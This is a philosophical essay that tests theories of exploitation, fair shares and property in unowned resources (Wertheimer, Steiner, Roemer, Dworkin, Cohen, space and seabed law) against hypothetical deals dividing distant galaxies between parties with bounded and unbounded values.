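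The trapped woman is worse off only in comparison with a fair deal. Defining a fair deal as an equal split of the surplus fails in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). A hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets about 99.9 percent of the surplus, so the definition would imply that she exploits the seller.

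Defenders of the galaxy deal often point out how well it satisfies the people who stay home, but a high level of satisfaction isn't enough to show that a deal is free of exploitation. The hiker also does extremely well by her own measure, and most people still think the seller exploited her.

Two of the earlier bargaining examples show how the theories differ. In the first, the 0.6 percent sale, the Earth-loving side owns half of each region and gives up all its distant resources for 0.6 percent of the nearby region. In the second, the single-stock split, both parties get nothing if they fail to agree, and the bounded party ends up with 4.6 percent.

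### The price in a competitive market

Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) tests a deal by comparing its price with the one that informed people under no special pressure would reach in a competitive market. John Locke had a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a merchant could charge the going rate for corn in a port close to famine, if people there could afford it, but that it would be unjust to charge a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100. The rescuer at the pit fails Wertheimer's test because competing rescuers would bring the price down to roughly the cost of a rope.

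The cheap sale fails too. Suppose each side consists of many independent owners, who all start with the same mix of nearby and distant resources. If distant resources were cheap, the exotic owners would want to buy more than the others could sell. They would bid against one another until half the distant resources cost half of the nearby region. In the cheap sale, the sellers receive less than an eightieth of that. A single buyer, or a cartel, could get such a low price only because the sellers had nobody else to sell to.

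A low price can still pass the test. If the Earth-loving owners began with 90 percent of both regions, competition would lead them to trade all their distant resources for the remaining tenth of the nearby region. Each unit would sell for only a ninth as much as before, because the buyers would have little to offer.

Vrousalis doubts that competition rules out exploitation. He imagines a society with few men and very many women, who are paid to raise babies. The women work long, hard hours, while the men work little and earn high salaries. Every market is competitive, yet the men seem to exploit the women. People selling galaxies could be in a similar position if there were very many of them and they had no other way to get a place near Earth.

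Wertheimer's test does not help with the single-stock split because nobody owns any of the stock before the parties agree, so there is no market price to compare the split with.

### Sellers who can afford to refuse

In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009), Mikhail Valdman argues that the deepest wrong in exploitation is extracting excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse. Both conditions are necessary. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) describe a desert café that charges thirsty hikers about what customers pay elsewhere. The hikers can hardly refuse, but the café doesn't exploit them, because its gain is moderate.

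In the cheap sale, the sellers can refuse because they keep half of the nearby region if the talks break down. If that region is the Milky Way, their half would contain at least 50 billion stars. On Valdman's account, the buyers therefore don't exploit the sellers, even by paying almost nothing. The buyers would be exploiting them if the sellers were about to lose Earth and had no other way to save it, or if the buyers had threatened to wreck it.

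The single-stock split is harder to judge. The bounded party cannot reasonably refuse when the alternative is nothing, but the linear party faces the same alternative. To accuse the linear party of exploitation, one would have to show that 95.4 percent of the stock is an excessive gain, and distant galaxies have no ordinary price to use as a standard, as water does.

Ruth Sample's account gives more weight to need. She argues that exploiters fail to respect the value of the people they profit from, for example by neglecting what they need for their wellbeing or by taking advantage of an injustice done to them. Someone with half a galaxy, or with 4.6 percent of the reachable universe, presumably has enough, so both deals would be acceptable as far as need is concerned. A deal that left some people without a habitable place would be unacceptable even if all of them signed it.

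Defenders of the galaxy split reason similarly. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that one rich person can still buy another's yacht for an unfairly low price. This is less serious than underpaying someone poor, but still seems unfair. The cheap sale of distant galaxies seems unfair in the same way.

Sample also objects to treating as a commodity a part of a person's being that should not be for sale. This objection would not normally apply to a distant galaxy, but it might apply to a sacred place that a community regards as part of its identity. Sample accepts, however, that an improper sale of this kind is exploitation only if the seller was already vulnerable.

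### Earlier injustice

For Hillel Steiner, exploitation always depends on an earlier injustice. A exploits B when A gains more from a deal, and B less, than they would have without that injustice, no matter who committed it. Someone who forgot to bring lunch will pay more than usual for a sandwich, and there is nothing unfair about that, but the higher price is more troubling if the buyer is hungry because somebody stole the lunch. In *Exploitation takes time*, Steiner distinguishes exploitation from robbery, in which the victim owns what is taken. Exploited people do not own what the exploiter gains or withholds.

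By this standard, the low-priced sale is not exploitative if the equal starting shares were just, which is a separate question. Suppose instead that the sellers once owned the entire nearby region and the buyers seized half of it. The seizure would be robbery, and the later sale would be exploitation because the buyers would be paying for distant resources with land they stole from the sellers, who would otherwise have had no reason to sell.

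John Roemer tests for exploitation by considering what would happen if one group withdrew from a deal and took an equal share per person of all transferable property. Roughly, that group is exploited if it would then be better off and the other group would be worse off. Suppose the single-stock split is between two groups of equal size. If the bounded group withdrew with half of the stock, it would go from 99 percent satisfied to practically 100 percent, while the linear group would fall from 95.4 percent to 50. This meets the main part of Roemer's definition, although the supposed victim loses only 1 percent of its ideal under the deal. Roemer also requires the exploiters to dominate the other group, and he admits that he has no clear account of domination.

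The cheap sale gives the opposite result. The Earth-loving side would have a utility of 50.5 if it withdrew with half of everything, and it has 50.6 after the sale. So the sale is not exploitative by Roemer's test, even though the price is less than an eightieth of the competitive one.

Critics of these theories deny that an earlier injustice is either necessary or sufficient for exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Matt Zwolinski in which an arsonist burns down a house and a builder charges the owner the normal price to rebuild it. The builder profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone. The rescuer at the pit, meanwhile, seems to exploit the woman even if she jumped in on purpose. Steiner's defenders could reply that people who cause their own troubles should expect to pay for help, since otherwise they could take risks and leave others to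 bear the consequences. A middle position allows the rescuer to charge her something for her recklessness, but not a million euros.

### Power over the other side

Vrousalis thinks that A exploits B when A profits from dominating her, which means, roughly, that B serves A's interests because of A's power over her. He notes that a good doctor also has power over patients, but helps them pursue their own health. On this view, a deal can be exploitative only if it leaves B at A's mercy, whether or not the price is fair.

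The cheap sale would then be acceptable if the sellers could ignore the buyers afterwards. But a party that owned every other galaxy might become strong enough to dictate what happened in the Milky Way. If it used that power to make the people there serve its interests, it would exploit them, even if it had paid them generously. So the sellers would need lasting protection against the buyers, which a higher price alone would not give them.

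In *Are we all exploiters?*, Ferguson (2020) changes the pit case so that the rescuer asks a fair price. The woman is as much in his power as before, but it is hard to see how he exploits her. Ferguson concludes that exploitation does require unfairness. He also quotes an earlier definition by Vrousalis, which covers only the use of someone's economic vulnerability to take the fruits of their labour. That definition would not cover the sale of untouched galaxies, though it would cover a later arrangement in which the buyers made people in the Milky Way work for them.

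### Can an unfair deal be worse than no deal?

Buyers accused of paying too little could answer that they didn't have to trade at all. Berkey, in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?*, sets out the reasoning behind this defence:

1. It is permissible for the buyers not to trade.
2. By the nonworseness claim, a consensual trade that benefits both sides is not morally worse than no trade.
3. An option that is not morally worse than a permissible option is itself permissible.

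The buyers may therefore trade on any terms that both sides accept and gain from. If they may leave the Earth-loving side at 50.5, they may also raise it to 50.6.

Zwolinski uses the nonworseness claim to defend price gouging, such as selling generators at inflated prices after a disaster. Few people blame those who stay home and sell nothing, so it seems odd to blame someone who brings generators and charges a lot for them. In *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008), he argues that gouging can be permissible, that it need not reflect badly on the seller's character, and that laws against it are not morally justified. In *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice* (2009), he adds that the nonworseness claim does not show that gougers are virtuous.

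Jeremy Snyder replies in *Efficiency, Equity, and Price Gouging* (2009) that high prices undermine fair access to essential goods. He agrees that efficient supply matters, but only as a means of giving everyone enough for a minimally flourishing life. His reply barely applies to the cheap sale, since the sellers already have plenty.

*The Paradox of Exploitation* (Ferguson 2013) examines a puzzle raised by this defence. The nonworseness claim alone does not show that exploitation is permissible, because exploiting people and refusing to deal with them might both be wrong, and refusing might be worse. A contradiction arises if one says both that no consensual deal that benefits both sides can be impermissible and that some such deals, perhaps including sweatshop contracts, are.

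A fuller version of the paradox uses an ordinary sale. Alice would sell an apple for anything over $1, and Bob would pay up to $2.50. The fair price is $1.50, but Alice asks for $2. If only fair deals are permissible, selling at $2 is wrong, but by the nonworseness argument it is still better than not selling. If permissible acts are always better than wrong ones, then not selling is also wrong, because it is worse than a wrong act. Alice would then have a duty to sell Bob the apple, though most people think she may keep it.

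At least one of these assumptions must be false. Many philosophers reject the nonworseness claim and say that Alice needn't sell, but that if she does, she must sell fairly. One could also weaken the claim, so that fairness matters but comes second to the welfare of the person who might be exploited, or accept that refusing to trade is sometimes wrong.

A duty to trade seems absurd for apples, but much less so for galaxies, since a good trade could nearly double both sides' utility. If the buyers have a duty to make such a trade, they cannot excuse bad terms by saying they could have refused. Berkey gives the example of a man who has the only dose of a drug that will save a woman's life. He bought it for $10 and demands 90 percent of everything she will ever earn. The nonworseness claim does not justify his terms, because he has a duty to let her have the drug for a reasonable price.

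The nonworseness claim also applies only to deals that harm nobody else. Environmentalists who want every galaxy left alone would be worse off if the buyers built on the ones they bought. So the claim could be true and still not justify the galaxy deal.

### Consent to unfair terms

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, doubts that unfairness alone can explain why exploitation is wrong. He assumes that an unfair price wrongs the person who gets it unless something cancels the wrong. Consent often does this, as when it turns an assault into a boxing match, and Ferguson argues that valid consent also cancels the wrong of an unfair price. If he is right, an exploitative trade must also involve something that makes the consent invalid, and that would be the more basic wrong.

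Ferguson gives the example of an old smartwatch that would sell online for $75. He could sell it for that price or give it to his neighbour, so he should also be able to sell it to her for $20. One might object that the $20 price is a favour, since he would not want more from her, while exploited people would gladly take more. Ferguson replies that the other party often cannot know whether a low price is a favour, so whether it was wrong would depend on luck. He also points out that people can validly consent to deals that harm them, such as buying cigarettes, and an unfair but beneficial sale leaves them better off than such deals do.

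Fraud, coercion, and pressure that interferes with a person's ability to deliberate all make consent invalid. Ferguson would explain the pit case as coercion, because the rescuer threatens to leave the woman there when he has a duty to help her. In Ferguson's contrasting example, a tenured academic takes a side job at unfairly low pay to support her photography hobby. She has a good salary, understands the offer, and could easily decline it, so on Ferguson's view her employer does not wrong her.

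The sellers in the cheap sale resemble the photographer, provided that they know what they are giving up. Ignorance would raise further problems. In the single-stock split, much depends on whether the linear party is free to refuse the deal. If people are entitled to some place to live, threatening to leave them with nothing is coercive, and their consent to 4.6 percent is not valid.

Vrousalis doubts that consent can settle whether someone is exploited. In his example, Charlotte loves Werther and gives him everything she has. He finds this flattering and amusing, does nothing to discourage her, and gives nothing back. Her consent is free and informed, but Vrousalis thinks Werther exploits her. Ferguson allows that some exploitation is permissible, so he could accept this and still deny that Werther wrongs her, though that seems too lenient.

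Others reply that some rights, such as the right to a minimum wage, protect people better if they cannot be waived. Ferguson answers that an unfair job still serves the worker's interests better than no job. If those interests justified a right to fair terms, he argues, they would also justify a right to be hired. But this argument leaves out the effect the right would have on the offers people receive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a monopolist who is forbidden to charge an exorbitant price might charge a reasonable one.

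This would probably work in the cheap sale. If the buyers had to pay half of the nearby region, they would still gain 49.5 units of utility, only slightly less than the 49.994 they gain by paying almost nothing, so they would have every reason to go ahead. The sellers would gain 49.5 instead of 0.1. A right to a fair price that people could not waive could therefore benefit even those who had nothing to fear if the talks broke down.

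### If every unfair price is exploitation

Almost all trade might be unfair by a strict standard. Ferguson gives the example of his bus ticket, which costs $5 whatever the weather. The ride is worth more to him on some days than on others, so a fixed price cannot divide the surplus fairly every day. Steiner's account has a similar problem, because most property has an injustice somewhere in its history. If every unfair exchange is exploitation, most purchases are exploitative, and often nobody can tell whether the buyer or the seller is the victim.

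Ferguson accepts that unfair trades are everywhere but adds a second condition for exploitation. A exploits B only if A gains unfairly from B and either believes that this gain wrongs B or is at fault for not realising it. A need not intend the unfairness. It is enough, for example, that a company opens a shop for strategic reasons, knowing that it will pay the staff unfair wages. The bus company, by contrast, has no reason to think that its fare wrongs Ferguson in particular. One awkward consequence is that a slave owner who honestly investigated slavery and found only propaganda in its favour would not count as an exploiter. Ferguson accepts this but adds that such cases must have been extremely rare and that slavery involves other wrongs.

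Small errors in the price of a galaxy would be like errors in the bus fare. If the parties to the single-stock split agreed on 4 percent, which is between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky shares, one of them might be getting slightly too much, but nobody could tell which.

The cheap sale is different because both bargaining rules and the competitive price would give the Earth-loving side the entire nearby region. Buyers who knew this and paid 0.6 percent could hardly claim not to know who had gained too much. It would also be hard for them to plead ignorance if, like Nardo, they had already wondered whether taking all the stars was "nice".

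### Who the victim could be

Values have no welfare and cannot consent, so describing the two sides of the deal by their values is only a convenient shorthand. If common-sense morality gets a poor bargain, any complaint belongs to the people who hold it. On Vrousalis's account, exploitation also requires a social relationship between the exploiter and the victim. Two sets of values in the same person have no such relationship, so on this account neither can exploit the other, even if the person later regrets the bargain.

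Even when the parties are separate people, one can take advantage of a fact about the other without exploiting them. Vrousalis distinguishes the features that make exploitation possible from those the exploiter uses. A pimp takes advantage of a woman's poverty to use her sexual capacities, and he exploits her as a person because these capacities are central to her life. The galaxy buyers take advantage of the sellers' contentment to obtain their claims to distant matter. Those claims are not central to the lives of people who hardly care about the stars, so the price could be unfair without the buyers exploiting the sellers in this sense. The case for exploitation would be stronger if the buyers used the sellers' contentment to get control of their home.

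Utilitarian buyers want the galaxies for the sake of other beings, but they still seem capable of exploitation. A charity that underpaid desperate workers so that it could help more people would still be taking advantage of them. Ferguson's 2013 definition, however, would exclude buyers with purely impartial aims, because it requires the exploiter's own egoistic preferences to benefit. Malmqvist and Szigeti, in *Exploitation and Joint Action*, consider exploiters whose gains go to others, a kind of case that they say philosophers have mostly ignored.

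The buyers could also wrong people they never trade with. Berkey changes the drug example so that ten people need the single dose. All ten beg for the exploitative deal, the owner chooses one, and the other nine die. It would be strange if only the survivor had a complaint. Berkey argues that the owner wrongs all ten, because he had a duty to all of them to provide the dose to one of them at a reasonable price. Suppose ten communities needed a home near Earth, and the buyers had room for one and a duty to offer it on reasonable terms. If the buyers gave the place to whichever community accepted the worst terms, the other nine would also have a complaint.

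## Who had a claim to the distant resources before the trade

In the cheap sale, each side began with an equal half, which made the arithmetic easy, but nobody actually holds such a share. A sale can be fair only if the seller had a claim to what was sold and the buyer did not start with an unjust advantage. Steiner's account of exploitation covers buyers who profit from an earlier theft, but nobody can steal a galaxy that has no owner. No one has made or visited another galaxy, so a claim to one has to come from a general theory of how people acquire unowned things.

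### Claims to things nobody made

In *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism*, Vallentyne compares several such theories. He defines natural resources as things that have no moral standing and that no agent has transformed. Other galaxies fit this definition unless someone already lives in them.

On one view, everyone owns natural resources jointly, and nobody may take any without the agreement of the rest. If that agreement has to be unanimous, a single environmentalist who wants the galaxies left alone could stop the deal. Vallentyne rejects joint ownership partly because it requires people to ask permission even when communication is very hard or expensive. That reason has less force while everyone still lives near Earth, because they could vote on the galaxies before the first ship leaves.

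Joint ownership also helps the sellers less than one might expect. Suppose in Nardo's example each side holds half of the nearby region, and neither may use the distant region until they agree. If the talks fail, the Earth-loving side has a utility of 50, compared with 50.5 if it owned half the galaxies outright, so it would gain by selling its consent for any price above zero. Failure to agree would hurt the exotic side far more, so sellers who bargain hard could still demand a great deal.

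Some libertarians hold instead that whoever first claims an unowned thing may keep it, without limit. Israel Kirzner defended this view by arguing that people who discover a resource create it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* rejects that argument. Taken literally, Kirzner's argument might give a galaxy to the astronomer who first noticed it. Vallentyne objects that no human created natural resources, so there is no reason for one lucky claimant to get all the benefit.

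John Locke allowed people to appropriate land if they left "enough and as good" for others. A party with linear values would not meet this proviso by taking all it wants, because it wants every galaxy, however many there are. Robert Nozick read the proviso as requiring only that an appropriation leave nobody worse off than they would have been without it. Vallentyne points out that this standard entitles other people to no more than their reservation price. In Nardo's example that price is 0.5 percent of the nearby region, so the cheap sale, at 0.6 percent, meets Nozick's standard.

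Henry George and Steiner interpret the proviso as giving each person an equally valuable share. With 20 billion galaxies and about 8 billion people alive, that is two and a half galaxies each by a simple count. Anyone who takes more than their share owes the others the competitive price of the excess. If the two sides have the same number of people and the exotic side takes the entire distant region, it owes half of the nearby region, which is a hundred times what Nozick would require.

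Vallentyne himself prefers a version by Michael Otsuka, which equalises people's opportunities for wellbeing and gives larger shares to those whose abilities or circumstances make a good life harder to reach. This could leave people who live well on very little with a smaller share. Vallentyne also thinks the fair-share condition must hold for as long as ownership lasts. If two people divide the world fairly and two more then appear through no choice of theirs, the old division is no longer fair. A division would also become unfair if bad luck changed what the resources were worth, for example if an owner's galaxies drifted out of reach.

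It is also possible that nobody can own a galaxy. The Earth-loving side would then have nothing to trade except a promise to stay away and not interfere. Their promise to stay away would be worth little because they weren't going anyway, so what they got in return would depend mostly on how much trouble they could cause by interfering.

### An auction with clamshells

Equal shares are easy to define when everything is alike. When people want different things, it is much less clear what an equal share contains. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, defends equality of resources, on which a distribution treats people as equals when no further transfer would make their shares of the total resources more equal. He explains it with an auction among people shipwrecked on a desert island, which works as follows:

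1. An auctioneer gives everyone the same number of clamshells to use as money.
2. He divides the island's resources into lots, and changes the lots when people ask for different ones.
3. People bid, and prices adjust until every lot has a buyer.
4. Anyone may then change their bids or propose new lots. The auctioneer repeats the process until nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own.

The condition in the last step is the envy test. "Envy" here means only that someone would rather have another person's bundle, regardless of their feelings.

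Suppose the two sides in Nardo's example each bid with 100 clamshells. The Earth-loving side spends all of its clamshells on the nearby region, and the exotic side spends all of its on the distant one. If the nearby region is the Milky Way, that one galaxy sells for as much as the other 20 billion combined. Each side values its own bundle at 100 and the other's at 1, so the division passes the envy test even though the exotic side's share is billions of times larger.

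It would pass even if very few people wanted the galaxies. Brown's *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation* moves the auction to a small planet where survivors of an alien attack have crashed, and gives the clamshells to individuals instead of nations. Suppose there are 100 bidders with one clamshell each, and only one has exotic values. The other 99 spend their clamshells on the nearby region, and the remaining bidder gets every distant galaxy for one clamshell. Each of the 99 values a ninety-ninth of the nearby region at about 1.01 and the whole distant region at 1, so none of them would swap.

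But the envy test is much weaker than the auction. After the cheap sale, the Earth-loving side has 50.6 percent of the nearby region, which it values at 50.6. The exotic side has the other 49.4 percent and all the distant resources, which the Earth-loving side would value at 50.4 in total. Neither side prefers the other's bundle, so the deal passes. Any trade that benefits both sides would pass in this example. They started with equal halves, so a side that gains has more than half of the total value by its own measure and must prefer its own bundle. Passing the envy test is therefore no evidence that the buyers paid a fair price. The auction would have required them to give up the whole nearby region.

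The test also doesn't account for what people do with their bundles. An environmentalist might have no wish to trade places with a galaxy's owner but still be appalled by what the owner builds there.

Both the test and the auction depend on an equal start. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, an exchange between Williams and Otsuka over what equality of resources requires, Otsuka quotes Dworkin's remark that the auction would have no appeal if the castaways had come ashore with different amounts of money. In Nardo's example, unequal money between the two sides has surprisingly little effect. With up to a hundred times as many clamshells, the exotic side would still spend them all on distant resources. Inequality among those who want to stay near Earth would do more damage, since the rich could outbid the poor for the same limited space.

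### Expensive tastes and modest wants

When there is only one kind of resource, the auction gives a different answer from Nash's rule. In the single-stock example, both parties would spend all their clamshells on that resource, so the bounded party would get half instead of the 4.6 percent it got under Nash's rule. The bounded party would have almost no use for most of its half, but it would own it and could give it away or leave it untouched.

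Dworkin contrasts equality of resources with equality of welfare, which would make people equal in enjoyment or in success at getting what they want. If success means the fraction of one's ideal that one achieves, equality of welfare gives the bounded party only 3.4 percent of the universe, the same share as under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Equality of resources would give that party half.

Dworkin's main complaint about equality of welfare is that it rewards expensive tastes. He imagines a wealthy man writing a will, whose children include one who is blind, one who is a playboy, and one who wants to enter politics to do good. Most people would leave extra money to the blind child but not to the playboy, who needs champagne to be as content as someone who drinks beer. Dworkin places the would-be politician somewhere between them. A utilitarian who wants to fill galaxies with happy beings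 resembles the politician more than the playboy.

In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) calls a taste expensive when its holder needs more resources than others to reach a given level of enjoyment or preference satisfaction. Linear values are extremely expensive in terms of preference satisfaction, because the linear party needs half the stock to get halfway to its ideal, while the bounded party needs 0.7 percent. The linear party may need no extra resources for enjoyment, because a utilitarian with a pleasant life on Earth could be as cheerful as anyone.

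Dworkin distinguishes three kinds of preference: personal preferences about one's own life, political preferences about how resources should go to others, and impersonal preferences about things like scientific knowledge or beauty that one will never see. A utilitarian's wish to give galaxies to future minds is political in this sense, and an environmentalist's wish to leave them alone is impersonal. A version of equality of welfare that counts only personal preferences would ignore both but still count an egoist's wish for a trillion copies of himself, which is an odd result if the aim was to discourage expensive tastes.

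John Rawls thought that people who need fine wines have no claim to extra income because they are partly responsible for their preferences. Cohen accepts this only for tastes that people could have avoided or could now lose. He would refuse to subsidise Dworkin's character Louis, who deliberately trained himself to need plovers' eggs and old claret. But he would help Paul, who loves photography, cannot afford it, and could not have avoided hating fishing, a cheaper hobby. Paul passes the envy test because he could buy a fishing rod as easily as anyone, and Cohen takes this as a reason to doubt the test.

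It is hard to say whether utilitarians are more like Louis or Paul. Many of them reasoned their way to their values, but they would say that they followed the arguments and could not simply decide to hold values that require fewer resources. Cohen remarks that a person with a costly taste in music typically regrets the cost, not the taste, and this seems true of utilitarians as well. He later revised his account so that it matters whether a taste rests on a judgement of value (Knight 2009 discusses the change), as scope-sensitive moral views clearly do. Still, compensating utilitarians would take far more than a subsidy for photography. In the single-stock example, full compensation would give the linear party nearly 97 percent of everything.

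The opposite worry is that a division based on satisfaction penalises people for wanting little. Cohen's example is Jude, who had very modest desires until he read Hemingway and began to want to watch bullfights in Spain. He now needs more money, though still less than most people need to be equally happy. A strict believer in equal opportunity for welfare would keep him poor because he could have stayed content at home. Dworkin would give him a full share. Cohen thinks Jude should get his trip but could reasonably accept somewhat less than a full share, because he turns money into happiness so easily.

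On Cohen's approach, the bounded party's fair share would presumably lie between 3.4 and 50 percent. Cohen also insists that a disabled man with a sunny temperament should get a wheelchair, however happy he is without one. Similarly, people who could be content with a single galaxy may still have a claim to more. Leaving them with less would reduce their wellbeing little, but their contentment does not mean they have agreed to it.

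### What a galaxy is worth

Dividing resources into equally valuable shares requires a way to compare them, but the parties to a galaxy deal disagree about what is valuable. Counting stars favours the exotic side's view, while measuring each side's own satisfaction leaves no common unit. A market price avoids both problems because it reflects what other people would give up to have the resource. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, the value of a person's share should reflect what others give up by not having it.

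This makes the price of a galaxy depend on who else wants one. Suppose three groups have 100 clamshells each, and two of them have linear values but incompatible plans. Together those two bid 200 for the distant region, and each gets half. The same galaxy now costs twice as much, relative to the Milky Way, as it did before.

Brown discusses three tests that a method of valuation should pass. It should not rest on an arbitrary prior distribution, leave people justifiably alienated, or discriminate unfairly. Critics say an auction fails the first test because people's desires depend partly on what they expect to own. Dworkin had raised a similar objection to equality of welfare, warning of a "fatal circle". Brown replies that the circle is harmless if people shape their wants around honest estimates of a fair share. That condition could easily fail for galaxies. If people had learned not to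 want them because they assumed somebody else would take them, their low bids would reflect the inequality that the auction should correct.

On alienation, Brown imagines Luddites who resent the high price of silicon because they reject the technology that uses it. He answers that the same auction puts a high price on the wood and reeds they use for crafts. People who think simulated minds are worthless might likewise resent galaxy prices that reflect demand for simulations. But the auction gives their own attachments equal weight, which is why the Milky Way costs so much.

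Avery Kolers gives a harder case. In an auction held in 1930, Bedouins who want to go on living in the Arabian Desert must outbid everyone who wants the oil beneath it, although they have no interest in the oil. Brown suggests selling some desert plots with rules that restrict drilling, so that oil companies have no reason to bid for them. An auctioneer could do the same for environmentalists by selling galaxies on which nobody may build, but he would have to decide how many of the 20 billion to restrict. If he restricted half, the environmentalists could get half the universe for very little. Brown says the auctioneer should respond to requests for different lots wherever feasible, but builders and environmentalists would request opposite rules for the same galaxies.

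Some people object to prices as such. Brown describes believers who think God has given every natural object its value, and who must buy sacred objects just to keep them off the market. He accepts that this is a burden but denies that it is unfair discrimination, since it does not leave them with fewer resources. His answer is less convincing if they have to spend much of their share protecting things they believe nobody should be able to buy.

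The builders of the first intergalactic probes might also claim that their work created most of the galaxies' value. Galaxies are worth nothing to a society that cannot reach them, just as silicon would be worth little if no one had learned to purify and use it. But Brown points out that people contribute indirectly to technologies by buying the resulting products, and that those who can't contribute may simply have had bad luck.

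### Fair gains from an unfair start

Even if the starting shares were unjust, the buyers might say that a trade is fair when the parties divide its gains fairly. Philosophers have a similar debate about international trade. *Egalitarian Trade Justice* distinguishes theories that begin with a general commitment to equality from theories that begin with the practice of trade. The philosopher Aaron James, who takes the second approach, argues that trading countries create the gains together and should share them equally, except that poor countries may get more. He also allows inequalities that come from differences in national endowments, such as population and natural resources.

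A rule of equal gains works well in Nardo's example when the two sides start with equal halves, since each then gets the whole of its preferred region. But if the Earth-loving side starts with only 10 percent of both regions, its utility is 10.1 and the exotic side's is 90.9. For each side to gain the same amount on Nardo's scale, 9.9, the exotic side would take all the distant resources and keep 80 percent of the nearby region, which it barely values. The Earth-loving side would get only the remaining fifth.

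A theory that starts from a general commitment to equality can condemn this, because it requires a justification for one side having nine tenths of everything. James's theory permits more of it, though *Egalitarian Trade Justice* argues that his own premises support stronger conclusions. In one example, two rich and two poor countries each gain 3 from trade. James welcomes larger gains for poor countries when they come from trade privileges, so the paper argues that there is no reason not to redistribute the gains afterwards, giving the poor countries 4 each and the rich ones 2.

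In ordinary trade, there is a good practical reason to ignore whether people acquired what they own justly. A shopkeeper can't investigate how each customer got their money, and governments can correct unjust incomes through taxes. This defence is weak for a deal that divides the reachable universe, because the parties would be setting the background distribution of resources themselves, and no larger institution would remain to correct it.

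### What the law allows now

Sutch and Roberts (2019) explain in *Outer Space and Neo-Colonial Injustice* that Roman law recognised two kinds of unowned thing. A *res nullius* became the property of whoever took control of it. Everyone could use a *res communis*, such as the open sea, but no one could own it. In the 1960s diplomats developed a third category, the "common heritage of mankind", which rules out appropriation and regulates access so that all countries benefit. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, promoted it in 1967 to avoid another colonial scramble like the one for Africa.

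Under Article I of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, countries must explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of development. Article II prohibits national appropriation of outer space or any celestial body by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use and occupation. More than 110 countries are parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The treaty sets no outer limit to space, so read literally, it prohibits any country from acquiring a galaxy, and therefore from selling one.

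The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further and makes the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Its parties agree to set up an international system for sharing the benefits when mining is about to become feasible. Only 17 countries remained parties after Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024, and none of them has launched its own astronauts. The agreement covers only the solar system, so it would not apply to other galaxies even if every country ratified it.

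Several countries have passed laws that let companies own what they extract in space. The United States did so in 2015, followed by Luxembourg in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. The American law disclaims sovereignty over the asteroid or planet. Its supporters compare this to fishing, where a crew can own its catch without owning the sea. The comparison fits less well when a civilisation takes apart an entire galaxy for its matter. Sutch and Roberts report that a senior American space official, Scott Pace, declared in 2017 that space was neither a global commons nor the common heritage of mankind. They argue that abandoning those principles would repeat the injustices of colonialism.

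The deep seabed has the most developed rules for sharing benefits. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the minerals beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind and puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of them. The Authority must share the financial benefits equitably, though a 1994 agreement weakened the original scheme. On the outer continental shelf, which has separate rules, a coastal state owes nothing for the first five years of production. It then owes 1 percent of the value or volume of production, rising by one percentage point a year to 7 percent. Developing countries that are net importers of the mineral are exempt.

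When the Authority's members met in July 2025, they still had not agreed on regulations for commercial mining, so there were no mining revenues to share. The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, including for areas the Authority regards as its own.

The convention also contains a rule for dividing a resource when one side knows much more about it. A company that wants to mine metallic nodules must propose a site big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for itself or for developing countries. If the exotic side had to divide the reachable universe the same way, it could make two lots that it values equally, one with the nearby region and 49.5 percent of the distant resources, and the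 other with the remaining 50.5 percent. The Earth-loving side would choose the first lot and get everything it wanted near home plus almost half the distant galaxies. The exotic side would have nothing left to trade for those galaxies.

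## Imagined cases about ignorance, consent and different values

Letting the Earth-loving side choose between two lots protects it against a better-informed buyer only if the people choosing understand what the lots contain and know what they want. Nardo's forum note about acquiring all the stars started an argument about this. He guessed that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, could easily buy claims to future stars from people today. But he said such purchases might be unfair because the buyers may know more about how soon space settlement will be possible and may better grasp numbers like 10^40.

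### A drought and a teacup

One critic replied with an analogy. You know that a drought is coming in ten years, but the people of a nearby village do not. You could warn them and share the water, but instead you buy up their rivers and reservoirs while they still think water is plentiful. When the drought comes, they have no way to escape it. The critic called this a slow but calculated form of murder.

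Almost everyone would condemn that purchase, and they could give several reasons. Water is a necessity, the buyer hides a fact that would make the villagers refuse, and a resource that everyone could use becomes private property. However, the villagers and the buyer have the same values. The villagers need water as much as he does, and differ from him only in what they know.

The galaxy deal lacks the worst feature of this case, because the sellers keep a home. How long that home lasts depends on how much they keep. The Sun will make Earth too hot to live on in roughly a billion years, while the smallest stars in the Milky Way will burn for trillions. People who sold everything outside the solar system would therefore face the equivalent of a drought far sooner than people who kept the whole galaxy. But astronomers have published these forecasts, so a buyer could hardly keep them secret.

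Nardo answered that the critic had misread the proposal, and offered a different case. Two alien species, the paperclip-maximisers and the teacup-protectors, own property on the same planet. The maximisers choose whatever gives the highest expected number of paperclips. The protectors choose whatever gives one particular teacup, a holy relic, the best chance of survival. They agree that the maximisers will colonise the cosmos and leave the protectors a sphere around their home planet, perhaps 100 light years across. The maximisers also promise not to endanger the teacup, for example by taking a gamble with a 60 percent chance of doubling the size of the universe and a 40 percent chance of destroying it. Nardo asks whether the maximisers are exploiting anyone, and whether it would be better to fill half the universe with teacups.

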